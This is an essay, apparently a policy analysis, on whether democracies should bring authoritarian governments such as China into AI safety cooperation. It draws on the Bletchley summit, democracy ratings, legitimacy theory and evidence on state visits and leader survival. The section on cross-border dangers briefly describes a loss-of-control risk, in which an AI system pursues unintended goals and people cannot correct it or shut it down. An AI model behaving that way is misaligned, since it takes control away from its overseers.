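# Including authoritarian governments in AI safety cooperation without losing legitimacy

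## The dispute over inviting authoritarian governments

In November 2023, at Bletchley Park, Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit, the first international summit on the dangers of the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had invited China, and senior members of his Conservative Party objected. Their disagreement was an early example of a wider dispute among democracies about whether to include authoritarian governments in AI safety cooperation. Such cooperation means joint or parallel action by states or their experts to reduce serious harm from advanced AI, and it can range from a shared statement to limits that inspectors check.

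James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, confirmed China's invitation in September 2023, a week after the public learned that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher on suspicion of spying for Beijing. The researcher denied spying. Cleverly said Britain could not protect its public from AI "if we exclude one of the leading nations" in the technology, HuffPost UK reported. Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader, wanted to keep China out because it was not part of the "free world", and warned that "engaging with them only makes us look weak".

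A week before the summit, Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, published a letter asking for the withdrawal of China's invitation. City AM's *‘No reasonable person’ can expect China to play by AI rules* quotes extracts from it. Truss wrote that the Chinese state had used technology in the "oppression of millions" and that Beijing treated AI as "a means of state control". Britain had already ordered equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei out of its 5G phone networks, and Truss thought the same caution should apply to the summit. She added that "no reasonable person expects China to abide by anything agreed" there. Her objection about oppression would stand even if China kept every promise it made, but evidence could support or weaken her prediction that it would not.

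The letter came out after a speech at the Royal Society that morning, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, in which Sunak (2023) argued that there could be "no serious strategy for AI without at least trying to engage" all the leading AI powers. He claimed only that the attempt was necessary, not that it would succeed.

Some Conservatives who wanted a tougher China policy still supported Sunak's invitation. One of them, the MP Bob Seely, called it "broadly good news" (Forrest and Devlin, 2023, *Liz Truss ‘deeply disturbed’ by Sunak’s invitation to China*). Seely thought China might watch what others were doing "and then do their own thing", but he preferred that risk to excluding China before talks had started. The government's position on China was also mixed. According to Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023), ministers had blamed Chinese state-backed hackers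 for the 2021 attacks on Microsoft's email servers. A government strategy paper had described China as an "epoch-defining and systemic challenge" but left room for "open, constructive and predictable relations".

### Which sessions China joined

China attended the summit, and Wu Zhaohui, its vice minister of science and technology, spoke at the opening plenary on the first day. Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* (2023) reported that the delegation asked at the plenary for developing countries to have more say. That day, 28 countries and the European Union agreed to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The countries included China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

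Accounts conflict on whether Chinese officials attended the second day. Forrest and Devlin had reported beforehand that they would attend only the first. Britain left China off its list of "like-minded" participants, and Wu did not appear in the group photograph. A day later, according to Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting*, Wu's ministry said that Wu had attended. Horsfall, in *For global AI regulation to succeed, China must have a seat*, wrote that Chinese officials were there on both days but were not invited to one meeting on safety and security risks. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks (2023)* reports that Wu joined the closed-door meetings of government leaders.

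Most of this is consistent if the second day's meetings are treated separately. Sunak chaired a small session of leaders and company heads, while Michelle Donelan, the science secretary, was due to lead a meeting of ministers. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the official record of the session on testing, lists ten countries and the European Union, but not China. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*, an American think tank's briefing on the follow-up meeting in May 2024, says that Seoul used the same invitation list as Bletchley, with China invited only to the ministerial meeting. Wu therefore most likely sat with the ministers on the second day and was not in the leaders' session on testing.

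It is less clear whether China could have joined the testing agreement. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, had said that in sessions for like-minded countries "it might not be appropriate for China to join", which sounds like a decision by the host. But Reuters reported that the Chinese ministry would not say why China "did not agree to the proposal", which sounds like a refusal. Neither government clarified this in its statements at the time.

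China endorsed the general declaration but had no part in the much more practical testing statement. In the declaration, governments recognised that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm, resolved to cooperate, and accepted that their approaches "may differ based on national circumstances", but they set no limits that an inspector could check. In the testing statement, governments and companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI backed tests of new models before and after release, and the governments planned to share methods and, where they safely could, results.

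Sunak nevertheless rejected the views of both those who had said Britain should not invite China and those who had said it could never get an agreement with China. He said "both were wrong" in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (Sunak, 2023). China's signature does refute the claim that it would sign nothing, but it doesn't refute Truss's prediction, because the declaration asks for so little that a government would struggle to break it.

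### The dangers that cross borders

The signatories used "frontier AI" mainly to mean highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. "Advanced AI" means the same thing here. General-purpose models can do many kinds of work, from writing software to answering questions about biology, so their makers cannot fully foresee how they will be used.

The argument for including rivals rests on the claim that many AI risks are "inherently international", which the signatories endorsed. One such risk is misuse, and Sunak's speech mentioned chemical and biological weapons, terrorism and cyberattacks. An attacker in one country can use a model from a second country against people in a third, so strict rules at home only partly protect the public. Another risk is loss of human control, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend and people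 can no longer correct it or shut it down. Sunak called this unlikely and noted that some experts think it will never happen. If it did, a system connected to the internet could operate beyond the borders of the country that built it.

Military accidents are the third danger. An automated weapon or warning system might misread an event and start or widen a fight between states before commanders could intervene. The case for talking to a hostile government is the most direct of the three here, because that government would be a party to the accident. Yet the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) mentions military use only as a further risk that was not the main subject on either day.

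A narrower case for engagement rests on shared interests. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American foreign-policy institute, argued for carefully limited talks between Britain and China on AI misuse by non-state groups and on systems that "simply go rogue", because either would harm both governments. In the same analysis, it described cooperation between China and the West as often technically inadvisable and expected no change on human rights or Chinese influence operations.

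### Which governments count as authoritarian

In this dispute, an authoritarian government is one that voters cannot remove through free and fair elections and that restricts the opposition, the press and the courts. Several organisations publish yearly ratings of which countries are authoritarian, and they draw the line in different places.

The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden relies on the judgements of more than 4,200 scholars and country experts. Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy Report 2026*, the institute's newest edition, sort countries into four types:

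- A closed autocracy holds no multiparty elections for its executive.
- An electoral autocracy holds them, but without enough freedom of expression, freedom of association or electoral fairness.
- An electoral democracy meets those standards.
- A liberal democracy also has courts and a legislature that restrain the executive, and it protects civil liberties.

Nord and colleagues count 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. For 21 countries the margin of error includes both categories, so the number of autocracies could be from 84 to 105.

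China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are easy to classify as closed autocracies, but sources disagree about India, which hosted the AI summit of February 2026. Nord and colleagues class India as an electoral autocracy and do not place it among the uncertain cases. It has held that rating since 2017, according to The Wire's *Democracy declines globally, India among largest electoral autocracies*. The *Democracy Index 2025* (2026) from EIU, the research arm of The Economist's publisher, gives India 6.96 out of 10 and ranks it 47th of 167. EIU counts it among the "flawed democracies", according to BusinessWorld's *Philippines slides 11 spots in EIU democracy ranking* (2026). *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026), from the American nonprofit Freedom House, rates India "Partly Free", with 62 points out of 100.

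The disagreement probably comes partly from method. EIU's analysts count political participation and political culture alongside elections and liberties, while V-Dem requires a country to clear a minimum level of electoral freedom. India is a poor fit for the definition of an authoritarian state above, because its ruling party lost its parliamentary majority in the 2024 election and had to govern with allies. Separately, V-Dem's experts report restrictions on the press and civil society, which have grown worse.

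Nord and colleagues have also reclassified the United States from a liberal to an electoral democracy, its first time outside the liberal category in more than 50 years. Pew Research Center's *Multiple indicators show a decline in the health of America’s democracy* reports that the country's score on their scale from 0 to 1 fell from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025, below every other member of the G7 group of rich democracies. Most of the drop came from declines in civil rights, freedom of expression and checks on the president, while elections were largely unaffected. Freedom House still rates the country Free, at 81 points, three fewer than the year before. The Polity Project, a smaller rating effort that Pew also cites, wrote in January 2025 that the United States was no longer a democracy. Some academics reject such ratings altogether. American voters can still remove their government, so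 the United States is not authoritarian in the sense used here, but anyone who proposes a club of democracies now has to say how much democratic decline they would accept in a member.

Ten of the 28 countries that agreed to the Bletchley Declaration are autocracies on V-Dem's ratings for 2025: the three closed ones, along with India, Indonesia, the Philippines, Rwanda, Singapore, Türkiye and Ukraine. Singapore also took part in the testing session that China did not attend, so "like-minded" evidently meant closer to "friendly" than to "democratic". Critics who objected to China's record on freedom raised no comparable protest about Saudi Arabia's.

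### Five degrees of inclusion

Governments can be included in AI safety cooperation to very different extents, but critics and defenders of the Bletchley invitation often argued as if a government were either included or excluded.

1. **Unofficial talks.** Scientists or former officials meet without binding their governments. Diplomats call this Track 2, and call official talks between government representatives Track 1.
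2. **A seat at official talks.** Government representatives attend and speak but commit to nothing. Wu's reported presence on the second day at Bletchley was of this kind, and Britain did not even acknowledge it.
3. **Signing.** The government puts its name to a text, as China did with the declaration.
4. **Co-writing the rules.** The government helps to decide what a text, a standard or a scientific assessment will contain. Every country at Bletchley, China included, promised to nominate experts for the panel behind a new report on the science of AI safety.
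5. **Hosting.** The government chooses the guests, shapes the agenda and stands at the centre of the photographs. Xi Jinping, China's leader, had that advantage in October 2023, when Xi launched China's Global AI Governance Initiative at a forum in Beijing, two weeks before Bletchley.

Governments need not move through these degrees of participation in order. A state's engineers can help write technical standards without the state signing any declaration, and a host may have little influence over the final text. The risks also differ by degree of participation. Objections about prestige apply most strongly to hosting and hardly at all to a private meeting of scientists, whereas the worry about what China might learn from its rivals applies even if it attends without speaking.

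### The two claims in dispute

Defenders of inclusion claim that no serious risk from advanced AI can be managed without the authoritarian governments that build or control it. Drawing on an expert workshop, Garfinkel and Heim argued before Bletchley, in *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?*, that a major AI power with careless safety policies could endanger every other state, and that export controls on advanced chips would probably only delay China's ability to build dangerous models. They added that China would be more likely to accept rules it could regard as partly its own, and that its policies were still unsettled enough in 2023 for outsiders to influence them. The argument depends on that last point more than its defenders tend to admit. If Chinese policy had already settled, or if China would have adopted the same safeguards on its own, an invitation achieved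 little.

Opponents claim that inviting these governments strengthens repressive rulers and yields promises they will not keep. The first claim can be true without the second, since a government might gain prestige from an agreement and still honour it. Garfinkel and Heim recorded a more practical objection from their workshop, that China's presence might put off other participants, increase discord and make people less frank, though they thought smaller side meetings could partly solve this.

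Some powerful leaders would rather have democracies set the standards among themselves. At the G7 summit in Evian in June 2026, with President Donald Trump present, President Emmanuel Macron of France proposed a platform for democracies to define standards for frontier models. He said regulation should keep the technology from "falling into the hands of an authoritarian regime", according to Politico's *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026). A month earlier, AI had come up between Trump and Xi during Trump's state visit to Beijing, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026).

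Governments can evidently pursue both courses at once. Both claims could also be true, since the same meeting could make the world safer and a dictator more secure. Judging the claims requires evidence on whether authoritarian governments have reduced danger in ways they would not have without cooperation, and whether it has strengthened their rulers.

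## What legitimacy means and who gains or loses it

Opponents of inclusion who say that an invitation strengthens a repressive ruler usually mean that it makes the ruler look legitimate. A ruler can look legitimate without being legitimate, and can gain legitimacy in the eyes of one audience but not another. The evidence that foreign contact helps rulers applies to only some of these effects.

*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane 2006) distinguishes two senses of legitimacy. An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, meaning the right to make rules and to penalize violations or reward compliance. It is legitimate in the sociological sense if people widely believe that it has this right. Either can exist without the other. For example, a censored public may sincerely accept rulers it never had the chance to choose, and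 voters may distrust a court that has the right to decide their case.

An invitation to a summit cannot give a government the right to rule. The claim that contact strengthens dictators is therefore a sociological prediction about what people will believe and do afterwards, and evidence can test it. Whether a summit or treaty deserves obedience is a moral question, so opinion polls cannot settle it.

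### Three kinds of legitimacy

Regime legitimacy is the belief among a country's own people and elites that their rulers are entitled to rule or are secure in power. People often hold both beliefs, but they can hold one without the other. For example, an army officer who despises the president but thinks the president can't be removed will probably not join a coup. Most research on foreign visits is about whether people believe a ruler is secure, so it offers little evidence about whether they believe the ruler is entitled to rule.

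International standing is a government's acceptance by other states as a respectable member of the international community and a maker of its rules. Foreign public opinion also affects it. Goldsmith, Horiuchi and Matush (2021) studied how a foreign leader's visit affects public opinion in the host country in *Does Public Diplomacy Sway Foreign Public Opinion?* According to a summary from Horiuchi's university (Dartmouth's *Study*, 2021), the public events around such a visit raised the host public's approval of the visitor's performance in office. A ruler can gain this sort of approval abroad without becoming safer at home.

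Institutional legitimacy is the acceptance of a summit, agreement or organisation as rightful and worth following. An event that raises a member's standing can lower the institution's legitimacy. In 2003 Libya, then under the dictator Muammar Gaddafi, chaired the United Nations (UN) Commission on Human Rights, which gave his government a respectable international office. But Buchanan and Keohane cite the commission as a body discredited by the membership of notorious human rights abusers. In March 2005 Kofi Annan, then UN secretary-general, called for replacing it with a smaller council whose members would need the votes of two-thirds of the General Assembly.

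Libya did so much damage partly because its conduct contradicted the commission's purpose. China's membership in a body that tests whether AI models can help people make biological weapons would not contradict that body's purpose in the same way, since China has its own reasons to fear such weapons. China's membership in a body set up to protect citizens from AI surveillance would be about as plain a contradiction as Libya's.

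### Legitimacy from participation and from results

An institution can claim acceptance because the right people took part in its decisions, or because the decisions do some good. Political scientists call these input and output legitimacy. Much of the disagreement about China's place in AI talks is about which kind matters more.

Buchanan and Keohane reject the simple view that an international body is legitimate if states agreed to create it. They argue that many governments are undemocratic and systematically violate their citizens' rights, so their consent cannot make an institution legitimate. Requiring every state's agreement would also give a "legitimacy veto to tyrannies". On this view, the Bletchley Declaration would have had the same moral authority without China's signature.

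They give more weight to the consent of democracies, and propose a strong presumption that an institution is illegitimate unless rights-respecting democracies continue to consent to it. They do not think this consent is enough, because weak democracies often have little real choice about joining a body such as the World Trade Organization, and because democratic governments answer to their own voters, not to the foreigners their decisions affect. They also reject worldwide democracy as the standard, since no global public or political structure exists to support it.

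Their own standard adds three substantive tests to democratic consent. An institution must not persist in serious injustice, especially violations of basic human rights. It must provide benefits that states could not otherwise get, and its legitimacy is in doubt if a feasible alternative would provide far more. And it must not depart grossly from its own procedures and goals. They weigh these tests together, so an institution may fail one and still deserve support when the alternatives are grim. An institution must also release enough information for outsiders to check its work and challenge its aims.

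Buchanan and Keohane designed their standard for institutions that issue rules and attach consequences to them. The Bletchley summit did neither, so the standard fits it only loosely and would fit a treaty body with inspectors much better. Still, their tests help to sort the arguments. Cooperation that gave a police state better tools for monitoring its citizens could fail the test on injustice, while a shared warning about engineered viruses would easily pass. The case for including China rests mainly on the test of benefits. If a safety agreement cannot reduce the danger without a leading developer of AI, leaving that developer out weakens the agreement's claim to be obeyed by anyone.

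Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, likewise allows that international institutions can have some legitimacy because of what they achieve, even if they are undemocratic and did not arise from free and fair agreement. This kind of legitimacy has to be earned, which is a difficulty for defenders of inclusion. If a summit admits an authoritarian government for the sake of results and gets none, it has no achievements to offset whatever it lost by inviting that government.

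Excluding authoritarian governments also weakens legitimacy by limiting participation. Buchanan and Keohane note that democracies tend to be richer and more powerful than other states, so an institution that answers only to them may work against the interests of the world's poorest people. A summit open only to the countries that V-Dem now rates as democracies would leave out China, India and Indonesia, where more than a third of humanity lives. People there would bear the consequences of a badly controlled AI system like everyone else, and would have good reason to see the summit's rules as belonging to other countries.

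Including a government does not ensure that its people are represented. Buchanan and Keohane look to independent groups outside the institution, such as campaigners and expert bodies, to gather information and press the interests that governments neglect. Authoritarian governments restrict such groups at home. If a delegation from Beijing is the only Chinese participant at a summit, the others hear from the state that regulates Chinese AI, which may be useful, but they learn little about what Chinese citizens want.

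### How a visit can keep a ruler in power

The most detailed evidence that contact strengthens rulers comes from meetings with American presidents. In *State Visits and Leader Survival*, Malis and Smith (2021) set out to explain why recent presidents have spent about a third of their days in office visiting or hosting foreign leaders, and why those leaders want the meetings enough to give something up for them. Most of the meetings take place outside any crisis, specialists know the policies better, and the leaders could talk by telephone.

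Their explanation is based on what a meeting reveals to a ruler's opponents. Suppose a general is considering a coup that would bring a gain B if it succeeded and a punishment C if it failed. The coup is worth attempting only if its chance of success is greater than C/(B + C). If the punishment would be four times as bad as the gain is good, the general needs to be more than 80% sure of success. No one outside the ruler's circle knows how strong the ruler is, so the general has to guess from whatever signs are available.

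A president deciding whether to meet a ruler makes a related calculation. The president wants something later, such as a trade deal or a UN vote, and will get it only if the ruler is still in office. The meeting takes up scarce time either way, and if the ruler falls soon afterwards, the president looks foolish or complicit. If the deal is worth 10, the time 2 and avoiding the embarrassment 6, the meeting is worth holding only if the ruler is more likely than not to survive, leaving aside any effect of the meeting on the ruler's chances.

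Once the meeting takes place, the general can infer that a government with a vast intelligence service expects the ruler to last. If that lowers the general's estimate of the coup's chance of success from 85% to 75%, the coup no longer looks worthwhile, even if it would have worked. The president doesn't have to like the ruler, mean to help, or know more than the general, as long as some of the president's information comes from sources the general doesn't have.

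Malis and Smith tested this by matching State Department records of presidential visits from 1960 to 2013 with data on when and how leaders lost office. The visits included both the president's trips abroad and foreign leaders' trips to the United States. Each observation was one leader in one year, and the main analysis covered 6,023 observations, 1,156 leaders and 955 removals. They used a hazard model, which estimates the risk that a leader who has stayed in office up to a given point will lose it then. They controlled for factors including economic growth, national income, the leader's age, elections, protests, strikes, riots, purges, alliances, and trade with and aid from the United States.

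A meeting with the president was associated with a 51% to 70% lower risk of removal, depending on the kind of visit and the version of the model. About one in six leaders in the sample lost office in a given year. For a leader at that average risk, the lower risk would mean a 5% to 8% chance of losing office. The figures pool democratic and authoritarian leaders, so they do not measure the effect on dictators alone.

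The results for different ways of losing office are more relevant to dictators. Regular removal follows a country's rules or conventions, as when voters choose someone else. Irregular removal is everything else, including coups and successful revolts. When the president travelled to the leader's country, the estimated risk of regular removal was 58% lower and that of irregular removal was 83% lower. For trips to the United States, the figures are 69% and 79%. Malis and Smith had expected a larger effect on irregular removal, because plotters and protesters depend heavily on guesses about whether others will join them. But the sample contains only 182 irregular removals, and the plausible range around the 83% figure runs from about 21% to 97%. The evidence for a substantial effect on coups and revolts is therefore much stronger than the evidence that this effect is larger than the one on elections.

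They also found larger effects when there had been unrest the year before, and for leaders whose human rights record the American government criticised most harshly. Both findings fit the theory, because opponents learn more from a meeting that nobody expected. This is uncomfortable for democracies, since unexpected meetings most help rulers who are abusive or have a weak hold on power.

In return, rulers' countries voted more often with the United States at the UN and bought more American goods in the year after a meeting. Gabon voted in 2011 for the Security Council resolution that authorised force in Libya, and its president, Ali Bongo Ondimba, visited the White House that June. Malis and Smith think the visit helped him stay in power. Their later paper, *Quid Pro Quo Diplomacy* (2024), models bargaining over what leaders receive for such support.

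### Do presidents simply visit the secure?

A president who picks only leaders with good prospects will produce the same pattern in the data even if the meetings do nothing. Malis and Smith's theory requires presidents to choose this way, because the general can learn something from a meeting only if presidents avoid rulers who are about to fall. As the theory predicts, presidents met less often with older leaders, with leaders in an election year and with leaders whose countries had recently seen unrest, and more often with leaders whose economies were growing. *A global game of diplomacy* (Malis and Smith, 2019) had already separated this selection from three other effects: what citizens learn from a visit, the material support that may come with it, and the way each citizen's caution makes the others more cautious.

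Their first remedy is to compare leaders who look alike on public measures of strength. This cannot rule out that presidents use secret information to choose whom to visit. If American intelligence knows that a coup plot has collapsed, the president may feel confident visiting a ruler who would have survived without the visit.

They then argue that selection alone would produce a different pattern. Survival is harder to forecast during unrest, and outsiders find coups harder to foresee than elections, so a president who was only choosing leaders likely to survive should choose less accurately in those conditions. Yet that is when visits and survival are most closely linked. The argument has some force, but their own cases suggest a reply. During the Arab uprisings of 2011, Barack Obama's administration kept its serving diplomats away from Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak, who soon fell, while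 Obama received King Abdullah II of Jordan, who stayed in power. If American officials could tell which leader was likely to survive, visits and survival would be strongly linked during unrest even if the visits had no effect.

Their yearly data create another problem. A leader who loses office in February has at most two months that year to meet the president, while one who survives has twelve. Meetings and survival would therefore be somewhat correlated even if the meetings had no effect.

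Malis and Smith's last remedy, an instrumental variable, could in principle solve all of these problems. It must affect which leaders get a visit without otherwise affecting which of them stay in power. American presidents turn more towards populous countries in their second term, and the appendix to the April 2019 draft of *State Visits and Leader Survival* uses that shift to isolate visits that happened because of the American political calendar and not because of the ruler's prospects. Those visits still lowered the risk of removal. The test fails if second-term presidents also help populous countries in other ways. Malis and Smith found no comparable shift in economic or military aid, but they acknowledge that they cannot exclude every other route. Covert support and arms sales are two that could matter.

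A meeting with an American president probably gives a ruler some protection, since the mechanism is plausible and several imperfect tests agree. The size of the effect is far less certain, and the 51% to 70% range is better read as an upper limit than as a measurement.

### Russian visits to rulers in trouble

Research on visits by foreign officials has concentrated on the United States and China, according to a review by Balcı (2024). Balcı and Aras (2025) studied Russian visits from 1991 to 2023 in *Giving a hand to autocrats*, published in the *Journal of Peace Research*. Unrest in a country generally discourages foreign officials from going there, but they found that unrest under an authoritarian government raises the chance of a high-level Russian visit. They connect this pattern to Russia's rivalry with the United States, particularly after the popular revolutions of the early 2000s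 that brought down governments friendly to Moscow.

The findings cover where Russian visitors go, and do not show that the visits kept the hosts in power longer. They do show that Moscow acts as though visits help, and that it does not wait for a ruler to look safe. This also limits what a democracy can achieve by staying away, because a ruler whom Western leaders refuse to meet during protests may well receive a Russian guest instead. However, a wavering general probably learns less about the ruler's real strength from a visitor known for propping up allies than from a cautious one.

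### Clubs of autocrats

Membership of an organisation, like a visit, can protect rulers. Maria Debre, a political scientist at Zeppelin University in Germany, has studied "dictators' clubs", regional organisations whose members are mostly authoritarian. Her 2025 book draws on 72 regional organisations between 1945 and 2020 and follows the survival of 119 autocratic regimes, according to a review published by the CIA (2025). According to Zeppelin University's *Maria J. Debre*, the book found that the organisations had helped rulers to withstand pro-democracy protesters, win over elites, present flawed elections as sound and escape some of the effects of international sanctions. They gave no similar protection against military coups, perhaps because a coup in one member state seldom threatens the other governments the way a popular uprising does.

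Regional organisations can help authoritarian governments both practically and by appearing reputable. The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, whose members include China, Russia and several Central Asian states, has an antiterrorism body that has helped governments blacklist and extradite opponents. According to *Understanding Authoritarian Regionalism*, an article in the *Journal of Democracy*, most regional organisations that autocrats create adopt a conventional agenda of economic integration, which makes them look reputable while they assist friendly regimes.

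Cottiero and Haggard (2022), in *Stabilizing Authoritarian Rule*, reached a similar conclusion by combining cross-country statistics with an examination of 29 of the most authoritarian regional organisations. Countries that belonged to deeply authoritarian organisations tended to become more autocratic. Selection is a problem here, as it is with visits, because rulers who intend to consolidate their power have good reason to join an organisation that will not object. The examination of the 29 organisations at least shows that they act in ways that harm democracy, which a correlation alone would not show.

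These findings do not apply directly to an AI summit that Britain or France hosts, because the protection comes from like-minded members who agree not to criticise each other and who share police intelligence and money. Cottiero and Haggard start from earlier research in which membership of democratic regional organisations improved a country's prospects for democracy. So who the members are seems to matter more than membership itself. A mixed body with a narrow technical task lies between the two cases that scholars have studied, and a rule against criticising members' internal affairs would move it towards the more dangerous one.

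### From presidents to officials and scientists

Most proposals for AI safety cooperation involve ministers, civil servants or researchers, not presidents. Observers can learn about a ruler's hold on power from a president's visit because the president's time is very scarce, the president has secret intelligence about the ruler, the public sees the visit, and the president loses something if the ruler falls. These reasons are all weaker for lower-ranking visitors. A computer scientist who flies to Beijing for a private workshop on testing models has no secret knowledge of Chinese politics and would not be embarrassed if the leadership changed the following month. A Chinese official weighing whether to oppose Xi Jinping would learn nothing from the trip.

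*Making it personal* (McManus, 2018), a study of threats from foreign enemies between 1950 and 2007, also ties the effect to the leader in person. Leaders' visits helped to deter attacks on the countries they visited, especially when strong statements of support accompanied the visits. McManus attributes the credibility of this support to what leaders personally stand to lose if they fail to follow through. A deputy minister at a technical meeting does not put a comparable reputation at risk.

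Governments act as if rank matters. When American officials needed to reach Mubarak during the protests of 2011, they sent Frank Wisner, a former ambassador who had been out of government service for more than a decade. Malis and Smith interpret this as a way to pass on a message without seeming to back a collapsing regime. They see the same caution in American policy towards the Nicaraguan dictator Anastasio Somoza. Presidents stopped meeting him in the 1970s as opposition grew, but bilateral aid and covert help continued until he fell in 1979.

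Reducing the ceremony around a leaders' meeting may achieve less than lowering its rank, since even a working visit to the Oval Office usually produces a photograph. In their 2019 draft, Malis and Smith divided visits to the United States into 1,190 that the State Department listed as private or working visits and 1,241 with a grander title. The estimated reduction in a leader's risk of losing office was 55% to 62% for private and working visits and 62% to 70% for the grander ones, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

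The number of guests also affects what an invitation signals. Britain invited 27 other countries to Bletchley, and it included China because of its place in the AI industry, so no one in Beijing could reasonably have taken the invitation as a British judgement that Xi was secure in power. Trump's state visit to Beijing in May 2026 was the kind of meeting that Malis and Smith studied, but Xi had no open challenger, and their theory implies that a visit changes few minds when everyone already thinks the ruler is secure.

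State media can also use footage of any foreign meeting to strengthen the belief that rulers are entitled to govern, whatever the meeting's rank and whether or not the visitor gave anything up to attend. Corda and Casiraghi (2026) place their own work among studies of how performances abroad reinforce legitimacy at home. The survival data cannot measure this effect, because a ruler may gain prestige for years without facing a challenge that would reveal it. The evidence therefore gives little reason to fear that expert meetings threaten hopes for democracy in China. It gives a president or prime minister more reason to hesitate before signing an AI agreement on camera with a ruler who already faces street protests.

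## When including a government reduces risk

A democracy might reasonably accept some political cost, even a photograph that helps a ruler who faces protests, if the agreement behind it made a catastrophe less likely. The argument that it would do so has five premises:

1. The danger crosses borders.
2. The government in question can cause the danger or prevent it.
3. Cooperation changes what that government does.
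4. The change lasts, or other governments can check that it does.
5. The reduction in risk is worth more than the cost.

If any of them is false for a given government and danger, the argument fails in that case. Sunak's claim before Bletchley that a serious strategy had to engage all the leading AI powers concerned only the first two.

### Harm that stays at home

Some harm from AI stays inside one country. When police use facial recognition against dissidents, or a welfare office relies on faulty software, the victims are mostly the country's own residents. Foreign governments may have strong moral reasons to object, but they can't justify a safety agreement as a way to protect their own people.

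Open-weight models are at the other extreme. Their developers publish the model's parameters, or weights, so anyone can download, alter and run it, and nobody can recall it. Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, released its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government testers, found the model's hacking skills significantly below those of the newest frontier models. A later release could be more dangerous, and a Chinese company's decision would then affect what criminals in Europe could run on their own machines.

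### Which authoritarian governments matter

China matters most, because its companies build the strongest models outside the United States. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of capability. On that index, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. CAISI (2026), the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. By November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned of a lag of up to nine months.

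According to Caixin Global (2026), Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the test-score gap between the best American and Chinese models at only 2.7%. That can be consistent with these estimates, which measure the gap in time, because a few percentage points can take months to make up.

Chinese companies trail American ones by seven or eight months, so an American company will probably be the first to build a system that people cannot control, if anyone does. China's participation would do little to prevent that. It would matter more for a lasting limit, because if American companies stopped at some level of capability, they could expect Chinese companies to reach it within about a year.

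China has much less computing capacity than the United States. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, has the capacity of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that it will reach 141,000 by early 2028. Export controls limit how fast Huawei can catch up, and *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that it will produce roughly 25 times less total computing power than Nvidia. The shortage makes China less able to train the largest models or run millions of copies of them, but it offers much less protection against a stolen or published model that a small group could use to plan an attack.

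The Chinese government must also be able to control its own developers. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American companies with dozens of strong Chinese ones. Beijing has more power over its companies than Washington has over its own, but it could still break a promise it means to keep if it supervises dozens of them poorly.

The Gulf monarchies matter instead for the computing capacity they may host. In May 2025 OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 announced plans for a one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi. If completed, it would be about as large as the biggest site now running, an Indiana data centre that Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists at 1,037 megawatts. The United Arab Emirates could increase the danger by failing to protect models from theft or by renting capacity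 to the wrong customers. But the chips are American and need export licences, so Washington can set security conditions when it approves the sales. Inviting the Emirates to a safety summit would add little to that control. Russia has no comparable AI industry, but its nuclear arsenal makes it relevant to any agreement about automated warning systems.

### Whether cooperation changes anything

The additional effect of cooperation is what a government does that it would not have done otherwise. An agreement can have no additional effect even if a government complies with it fully.

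Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, applied this point to treaties in general. They were responding to what they called the managerial school, scholars who had found that states usually comply with their treaties, that punishment has little to do with it, and that most breaches come from vague wording, weak administration or unexpected social and economic change. These scholars concluded that advice, funding and openness would do more for future treaties than penalties would. Downs and colleagues largely accepted the findings but thought the conclusion did not follow.

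A high rate of compliance with treaties may show only that governments chose easy ones, since they seldom spend years negotiating a treaty that they expect to break. "Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?" illustrates the problem with a school board member who wants to know whether cutting music budgets does any harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras rehearse 75% less than they used to, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. The orchestras make about the same number of mistakes, so she decides that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras that rehearse less may have chosen easier music.

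Downs and colleagues proposed measuring a treaty's depth, or how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Many celebrated agreements are shallow by this measure. They noted that SALT II, a Soviet–American arms agreement, left room for a 50–70% increase in nuclear weapons, and that most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol.

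They also explained why deeper treaties need stronger enforcement. In their example, two countries each charge tariffs of 100% when they do not cooperate. Both would gain if both cut their tariffs, but each would gain even more by cheating while the other kept its word. The threat that the other country will raise its tariffs again deters cheating. A 5% cut needs a threat of only two periods of high tariffs, but even a threat to raise them forever can support a cut of at most about 37%. As the cuts grow, the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefit of the treaty.

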